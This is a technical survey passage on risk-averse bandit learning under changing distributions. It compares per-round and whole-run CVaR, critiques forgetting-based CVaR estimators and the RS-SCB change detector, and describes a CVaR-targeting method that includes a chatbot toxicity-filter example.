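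A learner in phase one therefore can't tell which arm is better, even if it knows both current distributions exactly. Suppose the reward in phase two will be either 100 or 1, and the learner plays B in a share $x$ of phase one. Its whole-run CVaR is then lower than the ideal policy's by $4.45(1-x)$ if the phase-two reward is 100, and by $0.05x$ if it is 1. For every $x$, at least one of these losses is 0.049 or more. A longer run doesn't reduce this loss, so regret against the ideal whole-run policy, summed over rounds, can grow linearly after a single change. A learner with the same knowledge would have no regret in per-round CVaR. *Piecewise Stationary Bandits under Risk Criteria* (Bhatt, Fang and Li, 2023) assumes that improving one part of a mixture never makes the whole mixture worse, and this example also violates that assumption.

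If the phase with rewards of 100 comes first, the pool is the same, so the best plan at the start is still to play B when the choice between A and B arises. But a learner that considers only the remaining rounds will choose A once the rewards of 100 are in the past. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) defines a policy as time consistent if, at every stage, the rest of the policy is optimal given the history. The original plan is time consistent only if the learner keeps counting its past rewards.

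*Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) calls sticking to such a plan precommitment. It cites a result by Godin that minimising the CVaR of total costs is equivalent, under some conditions, to following a CVaR whose tail share varies over time. Similarly, in the two-phase example, when the other phase pays 100, the whole A-or-B phase belongs to the tail, so the learner should choose between A and B as if the tail share were 1. Nested CVaR applies the measure recursively from the last step backward. It is time consistent, but *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) describes it as hard to interpret.

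### Objectives that call for a mixture of arms

Tatlı and colleagues, who showed that a mixture can sometimes beat any single arm, study a broad family of objectives that they call preference metrics. For rewards that are never negative, the value of a distribution is

$$U_h(F) = \int_0^\infty h\big(P(X > x)\big)\, dx ,$$

where the function $h$ changes the weight of each probability. With $h(u) = u$ this is the mean, and with $h(u) = \max\{0, (u - 1 + \alpha)/\alpha\}$ it is the CVaR of the worst share $\alpha$. They proved that a single arm is always optimal if $h$ is convex, as it is for this CVaR. For every strictly concave $h$, there is at least one problem in which a mixture is better than any single arm.

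The main example is the Gini deviation, a measure of spread with $h(u) = u(1-u)$. If one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, and both otherwise give 0, each has a Gini deviation of 0.09. Choosing between them with equal probability gives a Gini deviation of 0.25. More spread can be desirable when predictability is a weakness, as it is for security patrols.

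A learner that wants to maximise the average of its best outcomes can also gain from mixing arms. Suppose one arm always pays 5 and another pays 10 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. The best half of the rewards averages 5 for either arm alone but 6.25 for an equal mixture. The formula that Tatlı and colleagues label CVaR averages the highest outcomes when applied to rewards, so their results for it don't describe a learner that wants to avoid bad outcomes.

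Their algorithms estimate each arm's full distribution, choose the best mixture from a grid, and play the arm that is furthest below its intended share. This generality weakens the guarantees. *Risk-sensitive Bandits* (Tatlı, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, bounds the regret per round for arms with rewards of 0 or 1. Even for the ordinary mean, the bound for its upper-confidence algorithm is of order $(\ln T/T)^{1/4}$, or about 0.06 after a million rounds, ignoring constants. An explore-then-commit algorithm has a bound of order $\ln T/T$, but it requires the gap between the best mixtures as an input.

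In experiments with three arms and 100 repetitions, the upper-confidence algorithm eventually achieved a higher Gini deviation than any single arm. The version that explores first was harder to test because the exploration phase required by the theory could take up most of the run. When it did, Tatlı and colleagues used a shorter phase.

### Holding whole-run risk to a target

A learner can't always match the ideal whole-run policy, but it can keep whole-run CVaR near or below a fixed target if it always has a safe option. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, showed how to do this for any sequence of bounded losses, even one that an opponent chooses in response to the learner. Their learner adjusts a single setting $\lambda$ instead of choosing among arms. For example, $\lambda$ might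 be the toxicity score above which a chatbot withholds a response. Let losses lie between 0 and 1, let $\alpha$ be the tail share, and let $r$ be the target for CVaR. In each round:

1. The learner uses the setting $\lambda_t$ and observes the loss $R_t$.
2. It computes a surrogate loss $\ell_t = c_t + \frac{1}{\alpha}(R_t - c_t)^+$, where $c_t$ is its current threshold.
3. It updates the setting to $\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t - \gamma(\ell_t - r)$, where $\gamma$ is a step size. The setting becomes stricter when the surrogate loss is above the target and looser when it is below.
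4. It chooses the next threshold to minimise the sum of all surrogate losses so far, plus a penalty for moving away from the middle of the range. The penalty matters less as data accumulate.

By the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula, the CVaR of the observed losses is the lowest average surrogate loss that any fixed threshold could have achieved. Step 4 keeps the learner's average surrogate loss close to that minimum, and step 3 prevents it from staying above the target. Chen and colleagues proved that the whole-run CVaR is at most $r + C/\sqrt{T}$ for some constant $C$. Earlier methods for average losses exceed the target by an amount of order $1/T$. The excess shrinks more slowly for CVaR because the learner must also find the threshold, and its regret in doing so is at least of order $\sqrt{T}$ in the worst case.

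The guarantee becomes useful only after many rounds. With a tail share of 0.15, the constants in the proof allow the CVaR to exceed its target by about $15/\sqrt{T}$. If the target is 0.1, the theorem guarantees a CVaR below 0.2 only after about 25,000 rounds.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on responses from the language model Llama 3.2-3B, with this target and tail share. One classifier supplied the toxicity scores for the filter, and another stood in for human judges and determined the loss. The responses came from a fixed distribution, one that gradually became more toxic, or one with sudden jumps. The realised CVaR stayed close to the target in all three cases. A fixed filter calibrated on the first 1,000 samples kept the CVaR well below the target because it withheld far more responses than necessary.

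They also used the method to divide a portfolio between US stocks and ten-year Treasury bonds from 1991 to 2025. It cut the share in stocks sharply during the 2008 financial crisis and the turbulence after the COVID-19 pandemic began. The CVaR over the previous 180 days rose modestly in such periods but stayed close to the target on average. They reported the risk and the allocation rather than the returns, so we can't tell from the results whether an investor would have been better off.

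The theorem also doesn't fully cover the portfolio, because it assumes that the learner incurs the smallest possible loss whenever $\lambda$ falls below its normal range. A chatbot can do this by withholding every response, but an investor who holds only Treasury bonds can still lose money when bond prices fall.

A whole-run target also permits long periods of severe harm. In a run of 10,000 rounds with a tail share of 0.15, the whole-run CVaR is the average of the 1,500 largest losses. If 150 consecutive rounds have the maximum loss of 1 and all other rounds have no loss, this average is $150/1{,}500 = 0.1$, which exactly meets a target of 0.1.

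### Matching the objective to the harm

Per-round CVaR suits problems where the harm in each round falls on a different person, such as when patients receive a drug one after another. Excellent results for later patients don't compensate an earlier one who was harmed, and better treatments next year don't justify giving a patient a riskier drug today.

Whole-run CVaR better suits an organisation responsible for all outcomes over a period. A company might want to limit the average harm from the worst 1% of its chatbot's responses in a year. A health agency might want to help the worst-off tenth of all its patients. If treatments are about to improve greatly, today's patients will make up much of that tenth, so the agency has reason to give more weight to today's patients' average outcome.

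An investor can use gains in one round to cover losses in another, so the relevant quantity is the CVaR of the total reward. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) interprets this as the average over the worst share of possible runs. Per-round and whole-run CVaR differ greatly in the crash example when a tenth of pulls crash. At a tail share of 0.1, the steady arm has the better per-round CVaR. Over 10,000 independent rounds, however, it earns 10,000, while the crash-prone arm averages about 16,300 even in its worst tenth of runs. An investor who can survive the crashes along the way should choose the crash-prone arm.

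The CVaR of the total is harder to optimise because applying a risk measure once to the total usually prevents the learner from solving the problem one step at a time (*Long-Term Sequential Decision Making under Risk*, 2026). Two parties may also judge the same decisions by different objectives. *Avellaneda-Stoikov and Cartea-Jaimungal as One Framework* (2026) gives the example of a regulator that limits a trading desk's end-of-day CVaR while the desk optimises a time-consistent objective during the day. The paper shows that these objectives are incompatible, so the desk can't satisfy the regulator simply by optimising its own objective.

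## Forgetting old losses: the Benac and Godin experiment

Benac and Godin judge each round separately, so their learner aims to play the arm whose next loss has the smallest CVaR. It follows the ε-greedy rule, pulling a random arm 5% of the time and otherwise the arm with the lowest estimated CVaR. It has no confidence margin or change-point detector, so apart from the random pulls, its choices depend only on how it estimates CVaR. Outcomes in this section are losses, and the tail share $\alpha$ is 0.1.

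The benchmark is the usual estimate of CVaR, the average of the worst tenth of all the losses from an arm so far. It is inaccurate when the distribution of losses drifts. Suppose an arm's losses are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 4 for the first 100 pulls and 1 for the next 100. The arm's CVaR is now about 1.75, but the estimate is about 5.6 because nearly all of the 20 largest losses come from the first 100 pulls. Even after 900 pulls at the lower standard deviation, the estimate would be about 2.7. A learner that tracked the mean would not have this problem, because the mean was zero throughout.

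### Two ways to forget

Both of the new estimators give more weight to recent losses, at a forgetting rate $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The weighted empirical estimator works in three steps:

1. It gives the $j$-th of an arm's $n$ losses the weight
$$w_j = \frac{\lambda(1-\lambda)^{n-j}}{1-(1-\lambda)^n} .$$
2. It finds the quantile, which is the smallest loss such that this loss and all smaller ones carry at least 90% of the weight.
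3. It takes the weighted average of the losses at or above the quantile.

At $\lambda = 0.5$, the latest loss of an arm with many pulls carries half the weight, the one before it a quarter, and so on.

The quantile moves with every new loss, so the learner can't compute the new estimate from the old one and has to go back to the list of losses. The dual recursive estimator avoids this by using the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula, which turns CVaR into a minimum of ordinary averages. For each arm and each threshold $c$ on a fixed grid, the learner stores a running average $E_c$. When the arm produces a loss $L$, the learner updates all the arm's averages:

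$$E_c \leftarrow E_c + \lambda\Big(c + \frac{1}{\alpha}(L-c)^+ - E_c\Big).$$

The estimated CVaR is the smallest $E_c$. Here is a small example with three thresholds and $\lambda = 0.5$:

| Threshold c | Start | After a loss of 3 | After a further loss of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10.5 | 5.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| Estimated CVaR | 0 | 1.5 | 2.25 |

The weighted empirical estimator would give 3 after both losses, because the loss of 3 has a third of the weight and so makes up the whole worst tenth. The recursive estimate is lower because the starting values of 0 still make up a quarter of each average. In general, ignoring the grid spacing, the recursive estimate after $n$ pulls is $1-(1-\lambda)^n$ times the CVaR of the weighted losses.

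Benac and Godin deliberately set the initial estimates to zero. Every arm's true CVaR starts above zero in their experiment, so these estimates are optimistic and encourage the learner to try all the arms early on. At $\lambda = 0.5$ this effect disappears after a few pulls. At $\lambda = 0.01$, the estimate for an arm with 22 pulls is still only a fifth of its CVaR, and the learner may keep returning to a bad arm long after its losses have revealed that it is bad. In the recursive method, $\lambda$ therefore controls early exploration as well as forgetting.

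The estimators can also differ after the starting values have faded. Suppose an arm's latest losses, newest first, are 2, 3, 1 and 10, and all earlier ones were smaller than 1. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the loss of 10 has a weight of about 0.06, so it fills only part of the worst tenth. The recursive estimator fills the rest with the loss of 3 and gives about 7.4. The weighted estimator counts the loss of 3 at its full weight of 0.25 and gives 4.4. This shortcut fails when a single value has a large share of the probability, as every recent loss does under heavy forgetting.

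Benac and Godin recommend the recursive estimator for long runs because it doesn't need the history of losses. In their experiment, however, it needed more memory than storing every loss would have. Their grid has 2,000 thresholds between −100 and 350, so eight arms require 16,000 stored numbers, while a whole run produces only 2,000 losses. The weighted estimator could use even fewer, because at $\lambda = 0.5$ everything before an arm's latest 20 losses has a combined weight of about one in a million. Storing 20 losses per arm, or 160 in total, would be enough. The recursion saves memory only when forgetting is slow and the run is long, or when a much coarser grid is good enough.

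### Eight arms with drifting variances

In the experiment, Benac and Godin simulated eight arms with normally distributed losses. At the start of each run they drew every arm's mean at random between 0 and 2 and its standard deviation between 1 and 2. The means then stayed fixed. The variances followed

$$\sigma_t^2 = \sigma_{t-1}^2\, e^{\epsilon_t},$$

where $\epsilon_t$ is a normal shock with mean zero and a standard deviation of about 0.0887, almost identical across the arms. A typical shock changes the variance by about 9%. They ran 1,000 runs of 2,000 rounds and tried 13 forgetting rates from 0.01 to 0.99. All methods faced the same simulated losses, which makes the comparison less noisy.

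They used three metrics:

- The hit rate is the share of rounds in which the learner played the arm with the lowest current CVaR. Because of the random pulls, even a learner with perfect estimates would average only about 95.6%.
- Average regret is dynamic regret in CVaR, divided by the number of rounds.
- Empirical CVaR is the average of the worst tenth of all losses in the run. This is whole-run CVaR, which they treat only as an informal indicator.

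Benac and Godin report that both forgetting methods clearly outperformed the benchmark in the long run and that neither was clearly better than the other. Rates around 0.5 were close to the best for regret and empirical CVaR, and good for the hit rate.

The average regret and the empirical CVaR depend heavily on a few extreme arms. Because the shocks accumulate, by the end of a run the most variable arm typically has a standard deviation nearly 300 times that of the least variable one, and the most volatile 2.4% of arms account for half of the average standard deviation. A learner that drops an arm after one huge loss does well on these two metrics even if it often misses the best arm, whereas the hit rate counts every miss equally.

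In this environment, random exploration also adds roughly 0.4 to the average regret, whichever estimator the learner uses. The learner picks an arm at random on 5% of pulls, and a randomly chosen arm has a CVaR of about 9, averaged over the run. Benac and Godin didn't vary the exploration rate.

### What a forgetting rate of 0.5 means

A weighted average is noisier than a plain average of the same number of losses. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted losses that would give the same precision:

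$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_j w_j^2} = \frac{2-\lambda}{\lambda} \quad \text{for an arm with many pulls.}$$

At $\lambda = 0.5$ this is 3. The learner is estimating the average of the worst tenth from the equivalent of three losses.

The age of those losses depends on how often the learner plays the arm. The learner pulls an arm that doesn't look best only at random, with probability $0.05/8$ per round, or once every 160 rounds on average. Over 160 rounds, a typical cumulative shock is $0.0887\sqrt{160} \approx 1.12$, which multiplies or divides the variance by about 3.

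| Forgetting rate λ | Effective sample | Of these, in the worst tenth | Average age of data, arm played every round | Average age, neglected arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 199 | 20 | 100 rounds | longer than the run |
| 0.1 | 19 | 1.9 | 10 rounds | 1,600 rounds |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.3 | 2 rounds | 320 rounds |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1 round | 180 rounds |

Benac and Godin suggest that such a high rate did well because the distributions change, which favours recent losses, and because each arm has few observations in its tail, which they think calls for larger updates. The second reason is doubtful, because scarce tail data is normally a reason to use a longer memory.

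A rough calculation points to a different explanation. For an arm with standard deviation $\sigma$ and one pull every $m$ rounds, the squared error of the estimated CVaR, in units of $\sigma^2$, is approximately

$$\frac{3.7\,\lambda}{2-\lambda} + \frac{0.0061\,m}{\lambda(2-\lambda)} .$$

The first term is sampling noise, where 3.7 is the large-sample variance of a CVaR estimate per normal loss. The second is the error from drift since the losses occurred. The sum is smallest at $\lambda \approx 0.04$ for an arm that the learner plays in every round, and at about 0.4 for an arm it plays once in 160 rounds. These values are only a guide, because the formula assumes small errors and the errors for neglected arms aren't small. But they suggest that a rate near 0.5 suits the seven neglected arms and is about ten times too high for the arm the learner is playing.

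The problem is that the Benac and Godin method weights losses by the number of pulls rather than the number of rounds. Discounted UCB ages its data by the round, so an ignored arm's margin widens until the learner tries it again. In the Benac and Godin method, an arm's estimate stays the same even if the learner ignores it for 500 rounds. Ageing by the round wouldn't change the estimate while the arm goes unplayed, since the method has no margin, but old losses would lose weight at different speeds depending on how often the arm is played. At 4% per round, an arm played every round would have an effective sample of 49 losses, while a rarely played arm's estimate would depend almost entirely on its latest loss.

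Even a rate that discounts old losses quickly can therefore leave an arm's estimate too high for a long time. If an arm has one unusually large loss and the learner stops choosing it, then at $\lambda = 0.5$ both estimators keep the arm's estimate at that loss or higher until the arm has been pulled three more times, because only then does the loss weigh less than a tenth. With random pulls alone, those three pulls take 480 rounds on average, during which the variance typically changes by a factor of 7. An estimate that is too low doesn't last long, because the learner plays the arm and soon collects new losses.

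Noise in the estimates also produces some extra exploration. A normal arm gives a loss above its own CVaR in about 4% of pulls. At $\lambda = 0.5$, a single such loss raises the arm's estimate to at least the size of that loss, and the learner switches if another arm's estimate is now lower. An arm whose estimate equals the true CVaR of the arm in play would thus get a visit about every 25 rounds instead of every 160. At lower $\lambda$, one loss moves the estimate less. The good results near 0.5 could therefore come partly from more frequent switching as well as from fresher estimates. Varying $\lambda$ and the exploration rate together could separate the two effects.

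The method works despite these poor estimates because the arms soon differ so much in volatility that even a crude estimate is enough to distinguish the worst from the best. By the formula above, the typical error for a neglected arm at $\lambda = 0.5$ is about $1.6\sigma$, almost as large as the $1.75\sigma$ by which the arm's CVaR exceeds its mean.

Normally distributed losses help too, because a change in variance affects every loss, not just the extreme ones. Rare crashes would be much harder to track. In the crash example, where arm B crashes in 10% of pulls and $\lambda = 0.5$, the recursive estimator ranks B as safer than A after six pulls without a crash. After a crash, there is a 53% chance that the next six pulls of B are all crash-free.

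### When risk changes but the mean doesn't

This experiment is useful mainly because only the variances change. The variation budget that Besbes and colleagues defined for mean rewards would be zero here. A change-point detector that compares average losses would have no change to detect, so any restart would be a false alarm. A learner that minimised the mean loss would need to identify the best arm only once and would then stay with it however volatile it became. In about one run in six, that arm would finish with a standard deviation above 10 and a CVaR of 19 or more.

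Later experiments on risk-averse bandits don't separate risk from the mean in this way. In the 2023 simulations by Bhatt and colleagues, each reward is a changing mean plus noise from a fixed distribution, so an arm's CVaR changes by the same amount as its mean. Alami and colleagues use outcomes of 0 or 1, for which the mean determines the CVaR. In both cases, a detector that tracked only the mean could, in principle, find every change in risk.

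### Why there is no regret bound

Benac and Godin give no theoretical guarantee and describe their simulations as exploratory. They argue that a general bound on the error of the CVaR estimate is impossible if the losses can change in any way. This is correct, since past losses then give no information about the next one, but it doesn't rule out a bound for limited drift. Besbes and colleagues had already proved one for mean rewards in 2014, and Benac and Godin list bounds under limited fluctuations as future work. They also suggest using extreme value theory, which models the shape of the far tail, when the tail share is very small.

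Several papers have since proved regret bounds by restricting the problem. Bhatt and colleagues assume abrupt changes that are large enough to detect, and Alami and colleagues assume abrupt changes in arms with outcomes of 0 or 1. For decisions on a continuous scale, *Risk-Averse Learning with Non-Stationary Distributions* (2024) bounds dynamic regret when the total drift is limited, and *Risk-Averse Learning with Varying Risk Levels* (2025) also allows the tail share to change. Trinh and colleagues analyse CVaR bandits with changing payoffs inside a tree search, but they assume that each arm's estimated CVaR eventually settles at a fixed value, whereas the variances in the Benac and Godin experiment never settle.

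None of this work shows how the two estimators compare with a change-point detector. Neither Bhatt and colleagues nor Alami and colleagues cite the 2021 paper or test its estimators. The closest comparison is Alami and colleagues' baseline, Discounted Risk-LCB, which combines an optimistic index with weights that decay with each round. They tested it only on abrupt changes.

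## A detector that watches the risk itself

A change-point detector that compares average rewards misses a change when an arm becomes more volatile around the same mean, as the arms did in the Benac and Godin simulation. Bhatt and colleagues built a detector that compares an arm's estimated risk in two successive batches of rewards, and combined it with an optimistic index. They motivate it with a hospital deciding which category of patients to schedule, where lengths of stay and costs vary widely between patients and can change abruptly after an event such as the COVID-19 pandemic. The method works with any risk measure that meets certain conditions, including the mean and CVaR. Outcomes in this section are rewards, and the tail share is 0.1 unless stated otherwise.

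### Heavy-tailed rewards

Averages become unreliable when rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are common. In their experiments, Bhatt and colleagues use a Student-t distribution with two degrees of freedom, where about one value in 100 lies more than 10 units from the centre. For a standard normal distribution, the chance is less than one in $10^{22}$. They assume only that $\mathbb{E}|X|^{1+\epsilon}$ is finite for some known $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. At $\epsilon = 1$ the variance must be finite, while smaller values also allow it to be infinite.

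The detector truncates extreme rewards to reduce their influence. For a batch of $w$ rewards, the limit is $w^{1/(1+\epsilon)}$, so at $\epsilon = 1$ it is 10 for 100 rewards and about 32 for 1,000. Truncation makes the estimate less noisy but biases it. The bias shrinks with larger batches because the limit rises.

The paper defines truncation in two ways, which can give different CVaRs. The main text replaces any reward beyond the limit with zero, while a footnote and the supplement replace it with the limit itself. In the crash example, one arm pays 3 but crashes to −10 in 10% of pulls, and the limit for a batch of 50 rewards is about 7.1. The CVaR is about −7.1 if the limit replaces the crashes, but 0 if zero replaces them. Replacing with zero also makes a crash to −7 count as worse than a crash to −10, because −7 is within the limit and stays unchanged.

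### The detector and the learner

The detector, RHD (Risk-sensitive Heavy-tail Detection), splits an arm's latest $2w$ rewards into an older and a newer half and truncates both. It reports a change if the risks of the two halves differ by more than a threshold $\beta$. The full algorithm, RS-SCB (Risk-Sensitive Switching Confidence Bound), has the same structure as M-UCB, with a share $\zeta$ of forced exploration and a restart of all arms when RHD reports a change on any of them. In M-UCB $w$ is the whole window, but here it is half, so RHD tests an arm only once it has more than $2w$ pulls since the last restart.

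In the other rounds, the learner plays the arm with the largest index, which adds two margins to the CVaR of the arm's truncated rewards. At $\epsilon = 1$, once an arm has enough pulls for the first bracket to be below 1, the index is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_k + 2q_1\left(\sqrt{\frac{\vartheta \ln t}{n_k}} + \frac{\vartheta \ln t}{3\sqrt{n_k}}\right) + q_1\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_k}} + \frac{1}{n_k}\right).$$

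Here $n_k$ is the number of pulls since the restart and $\vartheta$ is a constant greater than 2. The first margin covers sampling noise and the second covers the bias from truncation. Both raise the index, so it is optimistic. The constant $q_1$ bounds how much the risk can change when the distribution changes by a given amount, and also determines how long the window must be.

### What the theory guarantees

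The main theorem requires every change to be detectable, meaning that whenever an arm's distribution changes, its risk must move by more than some amount $\chi$. This rules out small changes, and also larger ones that leave the CVaR almost the same. Bhatt and colleagues describe RHD as a detector of general changes in distribution, but that is accurate only under this assumption, because RHD compares only the risks.

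They measure regret on the pooled rewards of the whole run. It is the expected difference between the risk of the learner's pool and the risk of the pool from a policy that plays the best arm in each stretch between changes. With $S$ stretches and fixed gaps between the arms, this regret is of order

$$\rho G \sqrt{\frac{SwK}{T}},$$

and in the worst case over all gaps it is of order

$$\rho G \ln T \left(\frac{SK}{T}\right)^{\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)} .$$

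The factor $\rho$ is the largest ratio of the distance between two arms' distributions to the gap in their risk, and $G$ is proportional to $q_1$. Multiplying the bounds by $T$ gives regret summed over rounds. When the variance is finite, both bounds then grow like $\sqrt{SKT}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. At $\epsilon = 0.5$, the worst-case bound grows like $T^{2/3}$. These rates use a forced-exploration share of $\zeta = \sqrt{SwK/T}$, which comes from the same trade-off as in M-UCB.

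Bhatt and colleagues treat $G$ as a constant, which hides how the bound depends on the tail share. Their supplement gives

$$q_1 = \frac{4+Q}{\alpha \min\{\alpha, 1-\alpha\}}$$

for CVaR, where $Q$ is a limit on the size of the $\alpha$-quantile. For small $\alpha$ this grows like $1/\alpha^2$. The half-window must be proportional to $q_1^2$ when $\epsilon = 1$, so $\sqrt{w}$ contributes another factor of $q_1$, and the whole bound grows like $1/\alpha^4$. For bounded rewards in a fixed environment, the unavoidable growth is only $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$.

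The learner must also know in advance the number of stretches, the length of the run, the exponent $\epsilon$, and the smallest change in risk it has to detect. If the length is unknown, Bhatt and colleagues suggest dividing time into periods that double in length and choosing new settings for each. More recent mean-reward methods require less prior knowledge. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* presents a method that requires neither the number nor the size of the changes, but its theory assumes that the number of samples the detector needs grows only like $\ln T$, while the RHD window grows at least like $(\ln T)^2$.

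### How often the detector finds a change

The experiments use five arms whose means start one unit apart. Each reward is the arm's mean plus noise from a Student-t, log-normal or Pareto distribution. At two, four or eight equally spaced change points, the mean of every arm moves by 2. The threshold $\beta$ is 1 and the half-window is $w = q_1^2(\ln T)^2$, with $q_1 = 0.5$ for the mean and 2.5 for CVaR.

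With Student-t noise and two changes, the detector found all the changes in the mean at every run length from 5,000 to 80,000 rounds, but only 5% of the changes in CVaR at 5,000 rounds.

Most of this gap comes from the length of the window. In a run of 5,000 rounds, the two halves of the window together need about 36 pulls of an arm for the mean and about 907 for CVaR. Two changes divide the run into three stretches of 1,667 rounds, which gives about 333 pulls per arm if the learner divides them equally. For the other CVaR experiments with Student-t noise, each cell of the next table gives the pulls per arm in one stretch, followed by the share of changes the detector found.

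| Rounds | Pulls needed to fill the window | Two changes | Four changes | Eight changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 907 | 333; 5% | 200; 1% | 111; 1% |
| 10,000 | 1,060 | 667; 50% | 400; 24% | 222; 7% |
| 20,000 | 1,226 | 1,333; 95% | 800; 48% | 444; 22% |
| 40,000 | 1,404 | 2,667; 97% | 1,600; 97% | 889; 53% |
| 80,000 | 1,593 | 5,333; 100% | 3,200; 99% | 1,778; 95% |

The detector found at least 95% of the changes in all six cases where a stretch is long enough to fill the window. It found about half in the three cases where a stretch provides a little under two thirds of the pulls needed. In those three cases, the window takes about one and a half stretches to fill after each restart, so the detector can react to only every second change.

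The low percentages are therefore weak evidence that changes in CVaR are hard to detect. Pareto noise is the clearest example. It is always positive, so its heavy tail is on the favourable side, and its worst tenth lies between 1 and about 1.05. A shift of 2 in such an arm's CVaR would be obvious from a few dozen rewards on each side of the change. Yet with two changes in 5,000 rounds, the detector found only 12% of them.

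### The tuning constant and false alarms

The value of 2.5 for $q_1$ is far below the theoretical value, which the formula in the supplement puts at $4/0.01 = 400$ or more for a tail share of 0.1. Because the window grows with the square of $q_1$, using 400 would make the window 25,600 times longer, or about 23 million pulls per arm for a run of 5,000 rounds. With five arms and two changes, a run would need more than two billion rounds for a stretch without a change to fill the window. Bhatt and colleagues treat $q_1$ as a tuning parameter and warn that a small value causes many false detections, while a large one slows learning.

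For light-tailed rewards, even 2.5 may be larger than necessary. *Change-Point Testing and Estimation for Risk Measures in Time Series* (Fan, Glynn and Pelger, 2018) derives the large-sample variance of a CVaR estimate. For independent, normally distributed rewards and a tail share of 0.1, this variance is 3.7 times that of the sample mean. A detector would need about 3.7 times as many pulls to find the same shift in CVaR as in the mean, while the experiment uses 25 times as many.

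Student-t noise is a much harder case. Its variance is infinite, as is that of the Pareto noise, although the experiment sets $\epsilon = 1$. If an arm is centred on zero and the detector truncates its rewards at $\sqrt{w}$, then in a run of 5,000 rounds with no change, the difference between the two halves has a standard deviation of roughly 0.5 for the mean and 0.7 for CVaR. With a threshold of 1, false alarms should be common for both. At these settings, the paper's inequality limits false alarms only to up to 53% of CVaR tests and gives no useful limit for the mean.

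Bhatt and colleagues report the share of changes found but no false-alarm rates. A detector that raises frequent false alarms will also raise one soon after most real changes, so the 100% detection rate for the mean could partly reflect an oversensitive detector.

The long CVaR window also increases the share of rounds used for forced exploration. In a run of 80,000 rounds with two changes, the formula for $\zeta$ sets this share at 39%, compared with 8% for the mean. At 5,000 rounds, the formula gives a share above 1, which would leave no rounds for the index. Yet in the published plots, the learner plays the best arm in roughly 60% of rounds or more when the objective is CVaR, so the experiments must have used a smaller share or left out the forced pulls.

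### Bad news arrives faster than good news

A CVaR detector reacts much faster when an arm gets worse than when it gets better. Suppose a noiseless arm always gives a reward of 2 and then drops to 0, and each half of the window holds 453 pulls, as in the shortest run. The CVaR of the newer half falls by more than 1 once zeros make up more than 5% of it, which takes 23 pulls. If the arm instead rises from 0 to 2, the CVaR takes 431 pulls to rise by more than 1, because old zeros fill at least half of the worst tenth until then. A detector that compared means over the same window would need 227 pulls in either case.

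This asymmetry is unfortunate for a risk-averse learner, because it is most likely to miss an improvement in an arm it avoids. With the settings for 80,000 rounds and two changes, a neglected arm gets a forced pull about every 13 rounds. The learner would take about 500 rounds to restart after such an arm dropped by 2, but about 9,800 rounds after it rose by 2. The drop hardly matters, because the learner was already avoiding the arm.

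### Only the location changes

Every change in these experiments moves an arm's mean and CVaR equally, so the results show the drawbacks of monitoring CVaR but not the benefits to the learner. An experiment that changed an arm's spread but kept its mean fixed could show a benefit. For normal rewards, raising the standard deviation from 1 to about 2.1 would then lower the CVaR by 2.

A second set of experiments tests a weaker version of the detectability assumption, which allows each arm's risk to fluctuate by up to $B^*$ between large changes, as long as $B^*$ is below $\chi/4$. The theorem then adds $3\rho G B^*$ to the regret per round. Bhatt and colleagues added a slow sine wave of amplitude 0.2, 0.5 or 1 to the rewards, and performance hardly changed. However, the wave was the same for every arm, so it never affected which arm was best. The two larger amplitudes also exceed what the theorem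 allows, since $\chi/4$ is 0.5 here and a wave's total range is twice its amplitude.

Bhatt and colleagues did not compare RS-SCB with other algorithms in these experiments, because they knew of no fair baseline for heavy-tailed, changing rewards under a risk measure.

### The condition on mixtures

Regret on pooled rewards is easiest to interpret if playing the best arm in each stretch is the ideal policy. Bhatt and colleagues ensure this by assuming relational invariance, which means that improving one part of a mixture never makes the whole worse.

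The supplement argues that CVaR satisfies this condition, but only for problems with two underlying distributions. Every mixture then depends only on the weight of the better distribution, and the argument assumes that CVaR rises with that weight, which is not always true. Suppose the tail share is 0.5 and one arm always pays 0, so its CVaR is 0. Another arm pays −1 a quarter of the time and 3 otherwise, so its CVaR is $(0.25 \times (-1) + 0.25 \times 3)/0.5 = 1$. In an equal mixture, the worst half consists of an eighth of the probability at −1 and three eighths at 0. Raising the better arm's weight from 0 to 0.5 therefore lowers the CVaR from 0 to −0.25.

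The upper bounds on regret still hold. They limit the absolute difference between the learner's risk and that of the policy that plays the best arm in each stretch, and relational invariance is not among the theorems' stated conditions. But the claim that no policy does better than that one fails, as the earlier example with two phases also shows. The lower bound for fixed gaps requires both relational invariance and a particular structure for the risk measure, and Bhatt and colleagues leave open whether the same bound holds for CVaR.

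None of this matters for per-round CVaR, where the best arm in each stretch is the ideal choice by definition. The proof of the upper bound works by counting how often the learner plays any other arm, and the same count limits the per-round regret.

### Mean, risk or whole distribution

A learner could also test for any change in an arm's distribution. *Kolmogorov–Smirnov Test-Based Actively-Adaptive Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Bandits* (Ghatak, Mohanty and Rahman, 2021) does this with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest vertical gap between two cumulative distribution functions. The learner compares its latest rewards from the arm that currently looks best with earlier rewards from the same arm, and restarts Thompson sampling if the gap is too large. The test can detect a change in spread even if the mean stays the same.

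The next table compares the three approaches for an arm with normal rewards. For each approach, the threshold is set so that chance alone would exceed it in one test out of 1,000. The table gives the approximate number of pulls each half-window needs for the expected difference to reach that threshold.

| Change | Mean | CVaR (α = 0.1) | Whole distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mean rises by one standard deviation | 22 | 80 | 52 |
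| The standard deviation doubles around the same mean | never | 26 | 292 |
| Only rewards above the mean change, moving twice as far from it | 136 | never | 292 |

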